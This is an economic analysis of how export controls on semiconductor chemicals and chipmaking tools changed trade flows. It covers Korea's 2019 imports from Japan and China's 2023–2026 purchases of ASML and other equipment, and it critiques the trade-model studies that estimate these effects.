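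### Korean chipmakers and Japan's 2019 controls

In July 2019, Japan began requiring government approval for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals used in chipmaking: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a plastic called fluorinated polyimide. The two countries were in dispute over a Korean court ruling that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had used as forced labour in the 1940s. Japan never blocked the trade, so any change in Korean imports came from the fear of refusal and the extra paperwork. This makes the episode a cleaner test of anticipatory buying than a control that also stops shipments.

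*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) used Korean customs data for the 18 months before the announcement and the 18 months starting in July 2019. In the table, 100 is the average monthly value of imports from Japan before the announcement.

| | Photoresist | Fluorinated polyimide | Hydrogen fluoride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's share of Korean imports before | 94% | 45% | 43% |
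| Imports from Japan, July 2019 | 192 | 109 | 17 |
| Average, July to December 2019 | 99 | 85 | 8 |
| Average, July 2019 to December 2020 | 110 | 83 | 12 |

Korean companies nearly doubled their purchases of Japanese photoresist in the month of the announcement. Two months later, purchases had dropped by two-thirds, and they stayed low for about half a year. The average for the second half of 2019 was almost exactly the old level, so by the end of the year the companies had bought earlier without buying more. Customs figures for Japan miss part of the stockpile, because Samsung also bought six to ten months' worth of photoresist from a Belgian supplier owned by the Japanese company JSR.

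Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan, by contrast, collapsed and did not recover, as Korean buyers turned to other sources, including domestic ones. Makioka and Zhang (2023) likewise found that the controls caused a large fall in Japanese exports to Korea of hydrogen fluoride but not of the other two chemicals. Some of the new sources were in fact Japanese suppliers that had moved production to Korea or shipped through their subsidiaries in China and Taiwan, according to the business-school case study *Three Core Items under Strengthened Export Controls*.

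Kim explains the difference with a model in which an importer decides each fortnight how much to buy from Japan and how much from elsewhere. The risk of refusal encourages the importer to stockpile Japanese supplies, while the paperwork makes them more expensive and encourages it to switch. The model reproduces the July pattern fairly well, with imports of 202 for photoresist, 129 for polyimide and 20 for hydrogen fluoride. In the model, importers' perceived risk of refusal peaks at about 45 per cent in August 2019. Kim did not measure what the companies believed, but inferred that figure from the number of news articles about the dispute and tuned it to fit the later import data.

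How buyers respond to a coming restriction evidently depends on how easily they can replace a product as well as on where they buy it now. Kim concludes that Japan's initial market share reliably predicts the response, with stockpiling likely above 70 per cent and switching below 50 per cent. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion implies, because polyimide and hydrogen fluoride had almost the same Japanese share, yet in July imports of polyimide rose slightly while imports of hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80 per cent. When Kim ran the model with the same paperwork cost and ease of switching for all three chemicals, hydrogen fluoride imports fell by only 39 per cent.

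On either measure, lithography machines resemble photoresist, because a Chinese factory that could not buy from ASML had almost no other supplier. Etching and cleaning tools, which Chinese companies also make, should show both stockpiling and switching. The Korean case is less useful for predicting what happens after the surge, because factories use up photoresist and have to buy more within months but can keep a machine running for decades.

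Korean buyers also stocked up on chemicals that Japan had not restricted. Kim used the model to predict how imports of 12 other chemicals would have responded to the same controls. For several, including phosphoric acid and varnishes, actual imports from Japan spiked much as predicted. The companies seem to have feared that Japan would extend its list. In early 2023, before Tokyo had formally begun to draw up its controls on chipmaking tools, Chinese chipmakers placed unusually large orders in Japan for partly the same reason, a source told the South China Morning Post.

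## How did China's purchases of chipmaking tools change as the rules tightened?

Chipmakers often wait many months for a tool, so trade figures reflect decisions buyers made much earlier. In early 2023, while Chinese companies were placing their unusually large orders in Japan, China accounted for 8 per cent of ASML's sales of new machines. By the third quarter, China's share was 46 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026).

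ASML's sales to China are easier to track than other toolmakers', but China's share depends on which sales are counted. In 2024 China accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's system sales, which cover new machines, and 36 per cent of its total net sales, which also include servicing and upgrades for machines already in use. The second figure is lower because Chinese factories buy a smaller share of the servicing and upgrades.

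News reports often confuse system sales with total sales. An AFP story on SpaceDaily said China accounted for 42 per cent of ASML's "overall business" in the third quarter of 2025, but ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* correctly gave that figure as a share of system sales. Caixin Global also describes ASML's system-sales shares for 2025 as shares of total sales. The table uses system sales throughout.

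| Period | China's share of ASML's system sales | Rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2023 | 8% | The Netherlands announces controls on newer immersion machines (8 March) |
| July to September 2023 | 46% | Japanese controls take effect (23 July), then Dutch ones (1 September) |
| All of 2023 | 29% | Dutch licences let ASML deliver newer machines until the end of December |
| July to September 2024 | 47% | The Netherlands restricts older immersion machines (7 September) |
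| All of 2024 | 41% | The US extends its rules to more foreign tools (December) |
| April to June 2025 | 27% | |
| July to September 2025 | 42% | The US introduces the Affiliates Rule (29 September) |
| October to December 2025 | 36% | The US suspends the Affiliates Rule (10 November) |
| All of 2025 | 33% | |
| January to March 2026 | 19% | |
| April to June 2026 | 14% | A bill in Congress proposes tighter tool controls (April) |

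### The rush in late 2023

China imported $4.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in October 2023, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, as Cao reported in *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders*. These Chinese customs figures cover every foreign toolmaker and include machines for making silicon wafers and flat-panel displays.

The American rule that BIS announced on 17 October and applied a month later can explain only a small part of the increase, which Cao attributes to stockpiling ahead of that rule. Sellers may have hurried out some tools that were ready to ship, but hardly any buyer could have ordered a tool after 17 October and had it through customs by the end of the month, so nearly everything that arrived must already have been on order. When those buyers placed their orders, they could foresee the Dutch and Japanese restrictions and the next update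 of the American rules.

The comparison with October 2022 also exaggerates the jump, because imports that month, when the first broad American controls took effect, were well below the year's monthly average. Imports for the whole of 2023 rose by only 14 per cent, to almost $40 billion, according to customs figures that Tsui reported in *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports* (2024). That implies imports of about $35 billion in 2022, or $2.9 billion in an average month. Imports in October 2023 were 47 per cent above that average, compared with 79 per cent above October 2022.

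Tsui, citing Bloomberg, adds that purchases of some equipment rose by as much as 1,000 per cent at the end of 2023. Such large increases can easily occur when the items traded are few and expensive, since going from one delivery a month to 11 is a 1,000 per cent rise. Tordoir of the Centre for European Reform pointed out that each lithography machine costs tens of millions of euros, so Chinese purchases of them could noticeably change the total value of Dutch exports to China.

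The timing of ASML's deliveries fits a rush to beat the Dutch controls. China's share of system sales peaked for the year in the quarter when the controls took effect, and ASML could keep delivering its newer immersion machines under licence until the end of December. But Caixin Global describes the surge as "backlog-fueled", meaning that ASML was filling earlier orders. The two explanations overlap, because a chipmaker that ordered in 2022 may have been worried about future controls or simply building a factory, and the delivery date would be the same in both cases.

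### Buying what the rules still allowed

After the licences for ASML's newer machines ran out, Chinese buyers turned to an older one. Their orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i dropped to zero in 2024, while orders for the less advanced NXT:1980i nearly tripled, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips, but the American licence requirement for it covered only certain advanced factories, so other factories could still buy it.

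The Dutch government began requiring its own license for the older model in September 2024, but it evidently kept approving sales, since Chinese factories could still buy the machine in 2026.

The committee also obtained figures for the number of lithography machines ASML sold. The table shows the percentage that went to China.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines | 26% | 45% | 70% |
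| Dry machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China bought 70 per cent of the 129 immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2024, or about 90. Its share of machines sold is much higher than its share of ASML's revenue because it cannot buy EUV machines, which cost far more.

Dry machines, which work without the layer of water, are useful mainly for older chips and the less demanding layers of advanced ones. The newer Dutch controls did not cover them, yet China's share rose from 36 to 64 per cent. Some buyers may have feared that dry machines would be restricted next. A simpler explanation is that China was building many factories for ordinary chips, which would have needed lithography machines even without tighter rules. But China's share of immersion machines rose considerably faster, as one would expect if the threat of controls added to ordinary demand.

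The other toolmakers' sales to China also grew. The committee found that the five together earned $38 billion from China in 2024, which was 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022. These are financial years, which for most of the five end before December. Lam's 2024, for example, ran from July 2023 to June 2024, so the 2024 total includes much of the late-2023 rush.

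Based on the committee's percentages, the five companies earned roughly $23 billion from China and $69 billion from the rest of the world in 2022. By 2024, revenue from the rest of the world had fallen to about $59 billion. Chinese customers were buying more while customers elsewhere were buying less, which left the toolmakers with spare machines. This helps explain how deliveries to China grew so quickly in an industry that cannot raise its output at short notice. Weak demand elsewhere also accounts for part of the rise in China's share.

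### The restricted buyers

The House Select Committee on the CCP counted how much of this equipment went to companies it calls restricted, meaning that the company or a known parent or affiliate is on the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, or a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. Of these lists, only the Entity List governs exports. The memory maker CXMT, for instance, counts as restricted although it is not on the Entity List. The committee's totals therefore include sales for which the buyer's identity did not trigger a licence requirement.

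Five restricted companies were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of every toolmaker between 2022 and 2024: SMIC, the memory maker YMTC, and three companies that the committee links to Huawei (SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn).

The table shows how much each group of toolmakers earned in 2024 from companies that were already restricted at the time of purchase. The committee gives these sums directly, but the totals for China are estimates based on the committee's percentages and ASML's accounts.

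| | Revenue from China | From companies already restricted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | about $11 billion | $2.98 billion | 27% |
| Tokyo Electron | about $5.8 billion | $1.23 billion | 21% |
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | about $21 billion | $0.79 billion | 4% |
| All five | $38 billion | $5.0 billion | 13% |

The three American companies' sales to such buyers had fallen by 56 per cent since 2022, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's had more than tripled. American law requires a licence for many sales that Dutch and Japanese companies can make without one, so the contrast is good evidence that listing a company limits what it gets from American sellers. It is weaker evidence that ASML took business from the American companies, because they don't make lithography machines, though Tokyo Electron does compete with them directly.

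Even American companies could often get permission. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and refused 22. Another applied for 66, of which BIS approved 39 and refused five. BIS returned the rest or had not yet decided on them. The committee thinks the approved equipment was very probably not the most advanced kind, but it could not identify the items from its data.

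Most of the $38 billion came from companies that were not restricted at the time, though many were restricted later. For four of the five toolmakers, 45 per cent of revenue from China between 2022 and 2024 came from companies that had been restricted by February 2025.

The change was sharpest at Lam. Companies already restricted when they bought provided 29 per cent of its Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7 per cent in 2024, a drop of about $900 million. Over the same period, the share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 39 to 59 per cent. The difference between the two shares came from companies that bought before Washington restricted them, and their purchases grew from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion. China's share of Lam's worldwide revenue rose from about 26 to 42 per cent.

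The committee suggests that these companies took over from the ones that had lost access, and their ownership supports this. SwaySure and Pengxinxu belong to the same Shenzhen state investment company as Pengxinwei, a Huawei-linked chipmaker. BIS listed Pengxinwei in December 2022 but did not list the other two until December 2024. Even the Affiliates Rule would not have covered them in the meantime, because their shared owner was not listed.

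But substitution cannot explain the whole increase, since the newcomers' purchases grew by about three times as much as the restricted companies' purchases fell. New factories must buy all their equipment within a few years, so these companies would have ordered a great deal anyway. BIS also chose its later targets partly because they were building up advanced production, so it is unsurprising that they were large buyers. Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue shifted in the same way, but by much less. The share from companies already restricted fell from 24.6 to 21.3 per cent, and the share from companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 47.2 to 51.3 per cent.

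The committee published these findings in October 2025 to argue for nine policy changes. It wants allies to align their rules and countrywide controls to be broader. It also wants the US government to restrict the components that Chinese toolmakers import and to bar factories anywhere in the world from using Chinese tools alongside American or allied ones. The toolmakers supplied the sales figures, so these are more reliable than the committee's explanation of why sales changed.

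### The decline that arrived late

ASML expected its boom in sales to China to end in 2025. In 2024 its chief executive predicted that China would account for "a bit over 25%" of system sales in 2025, and the company was still forecasting about 25 per cent in July 2025. The forecast looked right at first. China provided 24 per cent of ASML's total revenue in the first quarter of 2025, down from 36 per cent for 2024 as a whole.

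Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to restricted companies also dipped in early 2025, after BIS added SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn to the Entity List. The committee could not tell whether the two toolmakers had begun to limit these sales or had only postponed deliveries until later in the year.

China's share of ASML's system sales then jumped from 27 per cent in the second quarter to 42 per cent in the third, and ended the year at 33 per cent. The early dip had not lasted for China as a whole, but ASML's figures don't show how much of the rebound came from restricted companies. No new tool rule explains the rebound, because the Affiliates Rule took effect only on the second-last day of the third quarter.

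ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, dismissed concerns about stockpiling that October, according to Parameter. ASML's engineers install and service its machines, so the company has a good idea of whether customers are using them. But it also has reasons to play down stockpiling, because investors worry that sales may collapse afterwards and governments can use stockpiling as an argument for tighter controls.

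ASML (2025) told investors the same month that Chinese demand would be "significantly lower" in 2026 than in the previous two years. Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML remains cautious about 2026*, described China's buying spree as fading. In January 2026, ASML forecast that China would account for about 20 per cent of its sales that year.

Purchases fell in the first half of 2026. China accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's system sales in the first quarter and 14 per cent in the second, according to The Next Web's *ASML shares fell 6.5% after a report that China has started mass-producing*. Those shares amount to about €1.2 billion and €0.9 billion. Chinese factories therefore spent about €2.1 billion on new ASML machines in six months, less than the €2.3 billion or so they spent in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

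The drop between the two quarters is worth roughly four of ASML's immersion machines, so a few deliveries slipping from June to July could have caused it. The Next Web attributes the drop to Dutch restrictions on the newer immersion machines and perhaps to Chinese alternatives. Neither explanation is convincing, because ASML had stopped delivering the newer machines to China more than two years earlier, and China's own producer planned to make only about five immersion machines in the whole year.

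Between 2024 and 2026, China's share of ASML's total sales is also on course to fall by almost half, but its spending by only about 13 per cent. 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026) reports that by October 2026, ASML expected total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the year. China's share, about a fifth, would be about €8.9 billion. In 2024, when China's share was 36 per cent of a much smaller total, ASML earned about €10.2 billion there. The share is falling mainly because the AI boom has led customers in other countries to buy far more.

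### Did the MATCH Act start a new wave?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, 2026), a bill from April 2026, would align allies' controls on chipmaking tools with American ones. If it passed, it would be the biggest escalation of the controls since October 2022, according to The Next Web. Chinese factories could lose access to the older immersion machines they have relied on since 2024, so they have a clear motive to buy early.

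In October 2026, the Polish technology site Benchmark.pl reported in *Chińczycy rzucili się na sprzęt Holendrów. Chcą zrobić zapasy na 3 lata* (2026) that Chinese companies were buying chipmaking machines in bulk before a possible ban, in quantities that could last three years.

ASML's forecasts are consistent with a pick-up, though not necessarily with a rush of that size. In April, ASML (2026) expected total sales of €36 billion to €40 billion for the year. It has since raised that forecast while keeping China's share at about 20 per cent, so its expected sales to China have risen from about €7.6 billion to €8.9 billion.

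For China to account for about 20 per cent of ASML's sales in 2026, it would have to make most of its purchases in the second half of the year, because they were low in the first. If China buys about a fifth of ASML's servicing and upgrades, as the figures for 2024 imply, it spent about €3.2 billion in the first half. It would then have to spend about €5.7 billion in the second, roughly 80 per cent more, while ASML's total sales grow by 46 per cent. This calculation is sensitive to rounding. If China's share turns out to be 18 per cent, its purchases would grow by 53 per cent, not much faster than those of other customers.

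ASML explains the extra demand differently. In July, Dassen said that China was moving in step with the global market and that the additional orders came mainly from makers of logic chips serving customers within China, according to ASML (2026). In October, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese demand was strong and that he expected factory construction to support it in 2027 and beyond, as Zhang reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). Dassen argued at the same time that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML is lobbying against the bill, so it would be unlikely to say publicly that Chinese customers were rushing to buy before the bill took effect.

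Other evidence points to a real expansion. China's chip exports were worth $256.75 billion in the first eight months of 2026, 103.9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to customs data in Zhang's article in the state-run Global Times. The average price rose by 95.8 per cent, so China exported only about 4 per cent more chips. Chipmakers that sell their products for nearly twice as much have more money to add capacity and more reason to do so.

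Li (2026) reports in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that Chinese toolmakers have record orders stretching into 2027, driven by AI-related investment in memory, logic and packaging. A chipmaker equipping new factories would need foreign and Chinese tools at the same time, whereas one that only wanted to get ahead of a foreign ban could buy the Chinese tools later. Some of the domestic orders may also be a precaution by chipmakers that expect to lose their foreign suppliers.

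A new wave of orders would take longer to show up in the trade figures than the last one. In 2023 and 2024, customers outside China were cutting back, so ASML could send the spare machines to China. In 2026, its other customers want more machines than it can make. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines this year, roughly as many as last year, and is considering raising capacity by 30 per cent in each of the next two years. A Chinese chipmaker that ordered an immersion machine when the MATCH Act appeared may not receive it until 2027.

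The autumn trade data do not show whether China was stockpiling chipmaking tools. Yicai Global's *Tech Boom Helps China’s Trade Jump 38% in October* (2026) reports that China's imports of all goods rose 42 per cent in October 2026 from a year earlier, after rising 31 per cent in September. That total includes everything from oil to finished chips, and a technology boom would raise it even if no one were stockpiling tools. China had not published its November figures by 5 December.

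More detailed customs data would still need careful reading, because Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory factories in China, and the figures would count their purchases along with those of SMIC and CXMT. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reported on 2 December that Washington was still pursuing the MATCH Act and that the bill would make it harder for the two Korean companies to run and modernise those factories, so they have their own reasons to bring in equipment early.

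## How much of the surge did the controls cause?

Early in 2023, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, expected the company's exports to China that year to stay at about the 2022 level, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch lithography gear giant ASML expects steady China sales in 2023*. Instead, China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14 to 29 per cent. Fortune (2024) attributed the boom to Chinese chipmakers rushing to get machines before the Dutch limits took effect. ASML gave its investors another reason, reporting that over the previous two years its Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they had ordered. When customers elsewhere postponed purchases in 2023, the company said, it used the spare machines to catch up on those orders.

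If ASML is right, the main change in 2023 was that it could spare more machines for Chinese buyers. But TrendForce reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, traced the year's Chinese sales to orders that arrived at the end of 2022. By then the first broad American controls were in force, so the buyers may already have been nervous.

### Five explanations

Three other developments could have raised the value of China's tool imports: subsidised construction of factories for older ("mature-node") chips, a switch from American to Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and higher prices. Each of the five explanations predicts a somewhat different pattern.

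| Explanation | When imports rise | Which tools | Which supplier countries | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Between the first news of a restriction and its deadline | Those on the coming list, and those that might be next | Countries about to restrict | Imports fall below normal |
| Late delivery | When other customers take fewer machines | Whatever buyers ordered earlier | Those with long queues, above all the Netherlands | Imports return to normal once the queue clears |
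| Mature-node factories | Over several years, as buildings are ready for tools | Everything an older factory needs, including tools no rule covers | All of them | Imports stay high until the factories are full |
| Supplier switching | After October 2022, with a delay for delivery | Tools that both American and other companies make | Up in Japan and elsewhere, down in the US | No fall, and little change in total imports |
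| Higher prices | When tools are scarce | Those with few substitutes | Any | Value falls with prices, while the number of machines hardly changes |

Late delivery of earlier orders could account for almost all of ASML's sales to China in 2023. In the first quarter of that year, China made up about 8 per cent of ASML's sales but about 20 per cent of its backlog of unfilled orders, according to BNN Bloomberg. ASML (2023) put the total backlog at more than €38.9 billion, so the Chinese share was worth nearly €8 billion, roughly equal to its sales in China that year. But in April 2024, after a year of heavy deliveries, Chinese customers still made up about 20 per cent of the backlog, according to TrendForce's *ASML Reports China Accounts for 49% of Q1 Total Sales* (2024). They had evidently kept ordering, so old orders cannot explain why the boom lasted.

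ASML expected the controls to reduce its Chinese sales by 10 to 15 per cent in 2024, TechNode (2024) reported, but the dip did not follow. In the first quarter, just after the last licences for its newer immersion machines had run out, China's share of its system sales reached a record 49 per cent. The South China Morning Post's *Chip equipment giant ASML misses orders forecast, but China sales hold up* linked this to Chinese companies building capacity for older chips with tools the controls did not cover. That fits the factory-building explanation, but buyers who feared that the controls would extend to older machines would have behaved the same way.

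China would have built many of these factories without export controls. As CSIS points out, a government roadmap from 2015 already called for replacing most imports in key industries by 2025, three years before the United States first cut off a large Chinese technology company. But Wennink said in early 2023 that the first effect of the American rules had been to make Chinese chipmakers invest in capacity for slightly less advanced chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* likewise describes the controls as galvanising governments and industry in China. The controls therefore also caused some of the "ordinary" demand for tools, even if the buyers weren't trying to beat a deadline.

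### How a trade model can mistake a rush for an effect

Economists usually estimate the effect of a trade rule with a gravity model. The name comes from the observation that countries trade more with each other the larger their economies are and the closer together they lie. Recent versions don't measure size or distance directly. They allow every combination of exporter, importer and product its own normal level of trade, and they adjust for monthly changes such as a rise in all Dutch exports to China. Whatever change remains in the controlled goods going to China counts as the effect of the rule. This is a form of difference-in-differences:

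effect = change in controlled exports to China − change in comparison exports

Subtracting the change in one trade flow from the change in another isolates a rule's effect only if both would have moved in parallel without the rule. Buying ahead of a restriction breaks that condition. As an invented example, suppose Dutch companies normally ship 10 machines a month to China. Buyers hear that a Dutch restriction is coming and take 16 a month until it applies, after which shipments settle at 8. The restriction has cut normal trade by 20 per cent, but an analyst who uses the rush as the baseline will report a cut of 50 per cent. For an analyst studying an American rule from six months earlier, the rush falls in the "after" period and makes that rule appear to have raised Dutch exports by 60 per cent.

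The comparison group can also mislead. Suppose the Dutch companies ship 10 machines a month to China and 10 to other countries, and can't build any more. Moving two machines from the other countries to China raises deliveries to China by 20 per cent and cuts deliveries elsewhere by 20 per cent. Relative to deliveries elsewhere, deliveries to China have risen by 50 per cent (12 ÷ 8). ASML was moving machines between customers in this way in 2023.

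Hayakawa's *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (2024) tried to separate last-minute buying from the effect of the American rules. He used monthly exports from 36 countries to 190 destinations between January 2018 and September 2023, and compared chipmaking tools with hundreds of other kinds of machinery and electrical equipment. He first estimated how Dutch and Japanese tool exports to China changed after October 2022. He then added a term for "last-minute demand" from April 2023, just after Japan published its draft controls. The table converts his coefficients into percentages.

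| | Without the last-minute term | With the last-minute term |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, change after October 2022 | −29% (not significant) | −61% |
| Netherlands, further change from April 2023 | | +285% |
| Japan, change after October 2022 | +5% (not significant) | −18% (not significant) |
| Japan, further change, April to July 2023 | | +80% |

The Dutch result depends entirely on the extra term. Without it, a low winter and a high summer almost cancel out, and the American rule seems to have had little effect. The 285 per cent increase looks so large because it is measured from that low winter. Taken together, the two Dutch figures imply that exports from April 2023 were about 49 per cent above their level before October 2022. The same calculation for Japan gives 47 per cent.

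Hayakawa's term only marks a set of months, though, so it can't be used to identify why buyers received more machines in them. If ASML's account is right, China would also have received few machines while they were scarce and many once other customers were taking fewer. China's share of ASML's system sales tripled to 24 per cent in the second quarter of 2023, and an analyst quoted by DigiTimes believed that ASML had sped up its shipments to China. The model adjusts for total Dutch tool exports each month but not for which customers ASML chose to serve first.

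Hayakawa's figures offer some evidence that prices rose. The average value per item roughly doubled for both countries from April 2023, while the change in the number of items was not statistically significant. He suggests that buyers expected a shortage and paid more. But customs officers record only a total value and a count, so the average also rises when buyers choose more advanced models, as they might if those were about to be restricted. He also estimates that the number of Dutch items rose by 79 per cent, though the margin of error is too wide to rule out no change. The House Select Committee's counts of machines are more informative, because a price rise alone could not have increased China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold.

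### One customs code for every chipmaking machine

Trade statistics sort goods by Harmonized System codes, whose first six digits are the same in most countries. Code 848620 covers all machines for making chips, from cleaning tools to immersion lithography systems. Export-control lists are much narrower, so a study based on this code mixes goods that need a licence with goods that don't.

Trade under a customs code could grow even if a control worked as intended. Suppose restricted tools make up a tenth of that trade. If a new rule halves trade in those tools while the other nine-tenths grow by 20 per cent, the total still rises by 13 per cent.

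Japan's controls of July 2023 appear to be an example of this. In *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi used monthly data on Japanese exports from January 2021 to December 2023. Japan had restricted 22 types of chipmaking tool, all under code 848620, and one type of inspection equipment. Exporters needed an individual licence for each sale to China and about 160 other countries, but could use a general licence for 42 partners, including Taiwan and Singapore. The paper used these 42 partners, along with 27 kinds of machinery outside the new rule, for comparison.

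Relative to that group, exports of chipmaking tools to China rose by 21 per cent between the announcement and the start of the controls, and were 75 per cent above their earlier level after the controls took effect. Both increases held up in separate checks for seasonal patterns and existing trends. Exports of inspection equipment to China roughly doubled after the start date, while those to other countries that needed individual licences fell by about half.

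Anticipation of the Japanese rule can explain the first rise but not the larger one after the deadline. Hayakawa and his co-authors conclude that much of the growth was probably in tools that Japan had not restricted. The comparison group also raises the estimate, because Japanese exports to Taiwan were falling at the time.

Chinese import data divide the same code into ten kinds of tool, and the results differ sharply among them. After the controls began, imports from Japan of one type of deposition tool fell by about two-thirds, while imports of "step and repeat aligners", a type of lithography machine, increased fivefold. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that these aligners were older machines outside the controls, which Chinese factories may have wanted for making power chips for electric cars.

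Another lithography category, "other projection", comes closest to the pattern expected if buyers stocked up before the controls took effect. Imports from Japan more than doubled between the announcement and the deadline, then returned to about their earlier level. But imports of ion implanters, which Japan did not restrict, fell by up to two-thirds during the same four months, for no obvious reason. With ten categories and two periods, some large changes are likely to be due to chance.

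The Dutch figures in the study are the clearest sign of a rush. Chinese imports of Dutch machines in the "other projection" category rose roughly sixfold after the Dutch controls formally took effect in September 2023. The study labels those months "enforcement", but ASML could still deliver its newer immersion machines under temporary licences. These ran out in December 2023, when the study's data also stop, so the "enforcement" period covers only the final months of deliveries. The Dutch government partially revoked the licences shortly before they expired, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

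Product codes also can't show which company bought a machine. *The impact of US export controls on firms' export behavior* (Jinji, Ito and Matsuura, 2025) fills that gap with customs records of individual Japanese exporters. When the United States put a Chinese company on the Entity List, Japanese firms sold significantly less to that company and more to unlisted Chinese companies. In product-level statistics, the two changes would at least partly cancel out.

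### Did Chinese buyers switch suppliers?

The largest estimates come from *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It uses monthly data on exports of 32 kinds of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. The paper compares exports of US-restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports to China of related products outside the restrictions. It covers only rules that applied to the whole of China, so it excludes Entity List measures.

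| Exporter | Change in tool exports to China | Change in chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | +139% | No clear change |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| South Korea | No clear change | No clear change |
| Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |
| United States | No clear change | −22% |

The Japanese and American estimates for chips are less certain than the other estimates. Combined tool exports to China from the six economies other than the United States rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.5 billion a year. Bonnet and colleagues interpret this as Chinese companies switching to suppliers outside the American rules, partly because the companies expected Europe and Japan to impose their own restrictions.

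Switching can explain only a small part of such an increase. China imported about $3 billion of chipmaking machines directly from the United States in 2022, according to the customs figures that Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi reproduce. Hayakawa's separate study of the American rules found that US tool exports to China fell by 63 per cent after October 2022. If buyers had replaced all of those lost imports with machines from other countries, those countries would have gained less than $2 billion, about a sixth of the increase that the Joint Research Centre measured. Including the later growth that American companies missed would raise the figure, but not by enough to make switching the main explanation.

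A switch away from American suppliers is least likely to explain the increase in China's imports from Europe, which was the largest. Lithography machines made up 99 per cent of China's imports of Dutch chipmaking machines in 2022. China imported only $17 million of lithography equipment from the United States that year, against $2.5 billion from the Netherlands, so ASML had almost no American lithography business to take over. A switch is a more likely explanation for Japan, whose companies compete with American ones in etching, deposition and cleaning.

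Even the American decline is in doubt, because Hayakawa found a large drop and the Joint Research Centre found none. Perhaps they differ because Hayakawa's data end in September 2023, before a modest recovery in late 2023 and early 2024. Hayakawa's method also weights all trade flows equally, while the Joint Research Centre's main method gives larger flows more weight.

The increase in China's imports from Singapore may include many machines made by American companies. Applied Materials and KLA manufacture there, and Lam is expanding in Malaysia. In 2025, China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore, $3.4 billion from Malaysia and only about $2 billion directly from the United States, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis republished by KrASIA. Yet the three American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. A study based on customs data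 will count a machine shipped from Singapore as a sale lost to the United States, even if an American company made it.

The timing gives anticipation more support. Bonnet and colleagues found no increase in tool exports in the first seven months after a restriction, and a dip in one of them. Exports then jumped to almost twice the expected level in the eighth month and more than two and a half times that level in the tenth. Counting from October 2022, when the United States first restricted tools, the eighth to tenth months are June to August 2023, when the Japanese and Dutch deadlines were approaching. Bonnet and colleagues interpret the way the effect builds up as a lasting change of suppliers, but their monthly estimates stop at the tenth month, in the middle of the rush. An eight-month delay would also be normal for a buyer who lost an American supplier and had to wait for a new machine.

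The paper notes that anticipation of the rules could undermine its method, and tests for this by checking whether exports were already diverging before the rules. It reports no significant divergence, although its table shows one eight months beforehand. One such result in nine could easily be chance. The test would still miss the main problem, because it covers only the months before the American rule whose effect the paper measures, and the rush to beat the Dutch and Japanese rules came later.

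Chinese demand for chipmaking tools was also rising for other reasons. The state's main chip investment fund had put in about $20 billion in its first phase and another $28 billion in a second phase from 2019, and new factories were opening in 2023. When Bonnet and colleagues adjusted for monthly changes in Chinese demand for each broader group of products, the estimated increase in tool exports fell from 66 to 37 per cent. They mention this only in a footnote, as a sign that the result is robust, but almost half of the estimated effect disappears once the model allows for the possibility that China was buying more of this sort of equipment generally.

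### Korean chips as a comparison

For chips, by contrast, the estimated effects were negative. Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, studied monthly Korean exports from January 2018 to March 2024, using ten-digit product codes matched to American control-list entries. After October 2022, Korean chip exports to China were 14 per cent lower than expected from a comparison with other products and destinations, and memory-chip exports were 32 per cent lower. Hayakawa, using broader codes, estimates that Korean memory-chip exports were 31 per cent lower.

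The average price of the memory chips that Korea sold to China fell by 35 per cent relative to the comparison, with no clear change in quantity. Kim and Cho infer that Korean companies replaced advanced chips with simpler ones to stay within the rules. But China and Hong Kong took about 72 per cent of Korea's memory exports in 2022, so the comparison relies heavily on the remaining 28 per cent. If expensive memory for AI chips increasingly went to packaging plants in Taiwan, the average price of exports outside China and Hong Kong would have risen, and Chinese purchases would look cheaper by comparison even if they had not changed.

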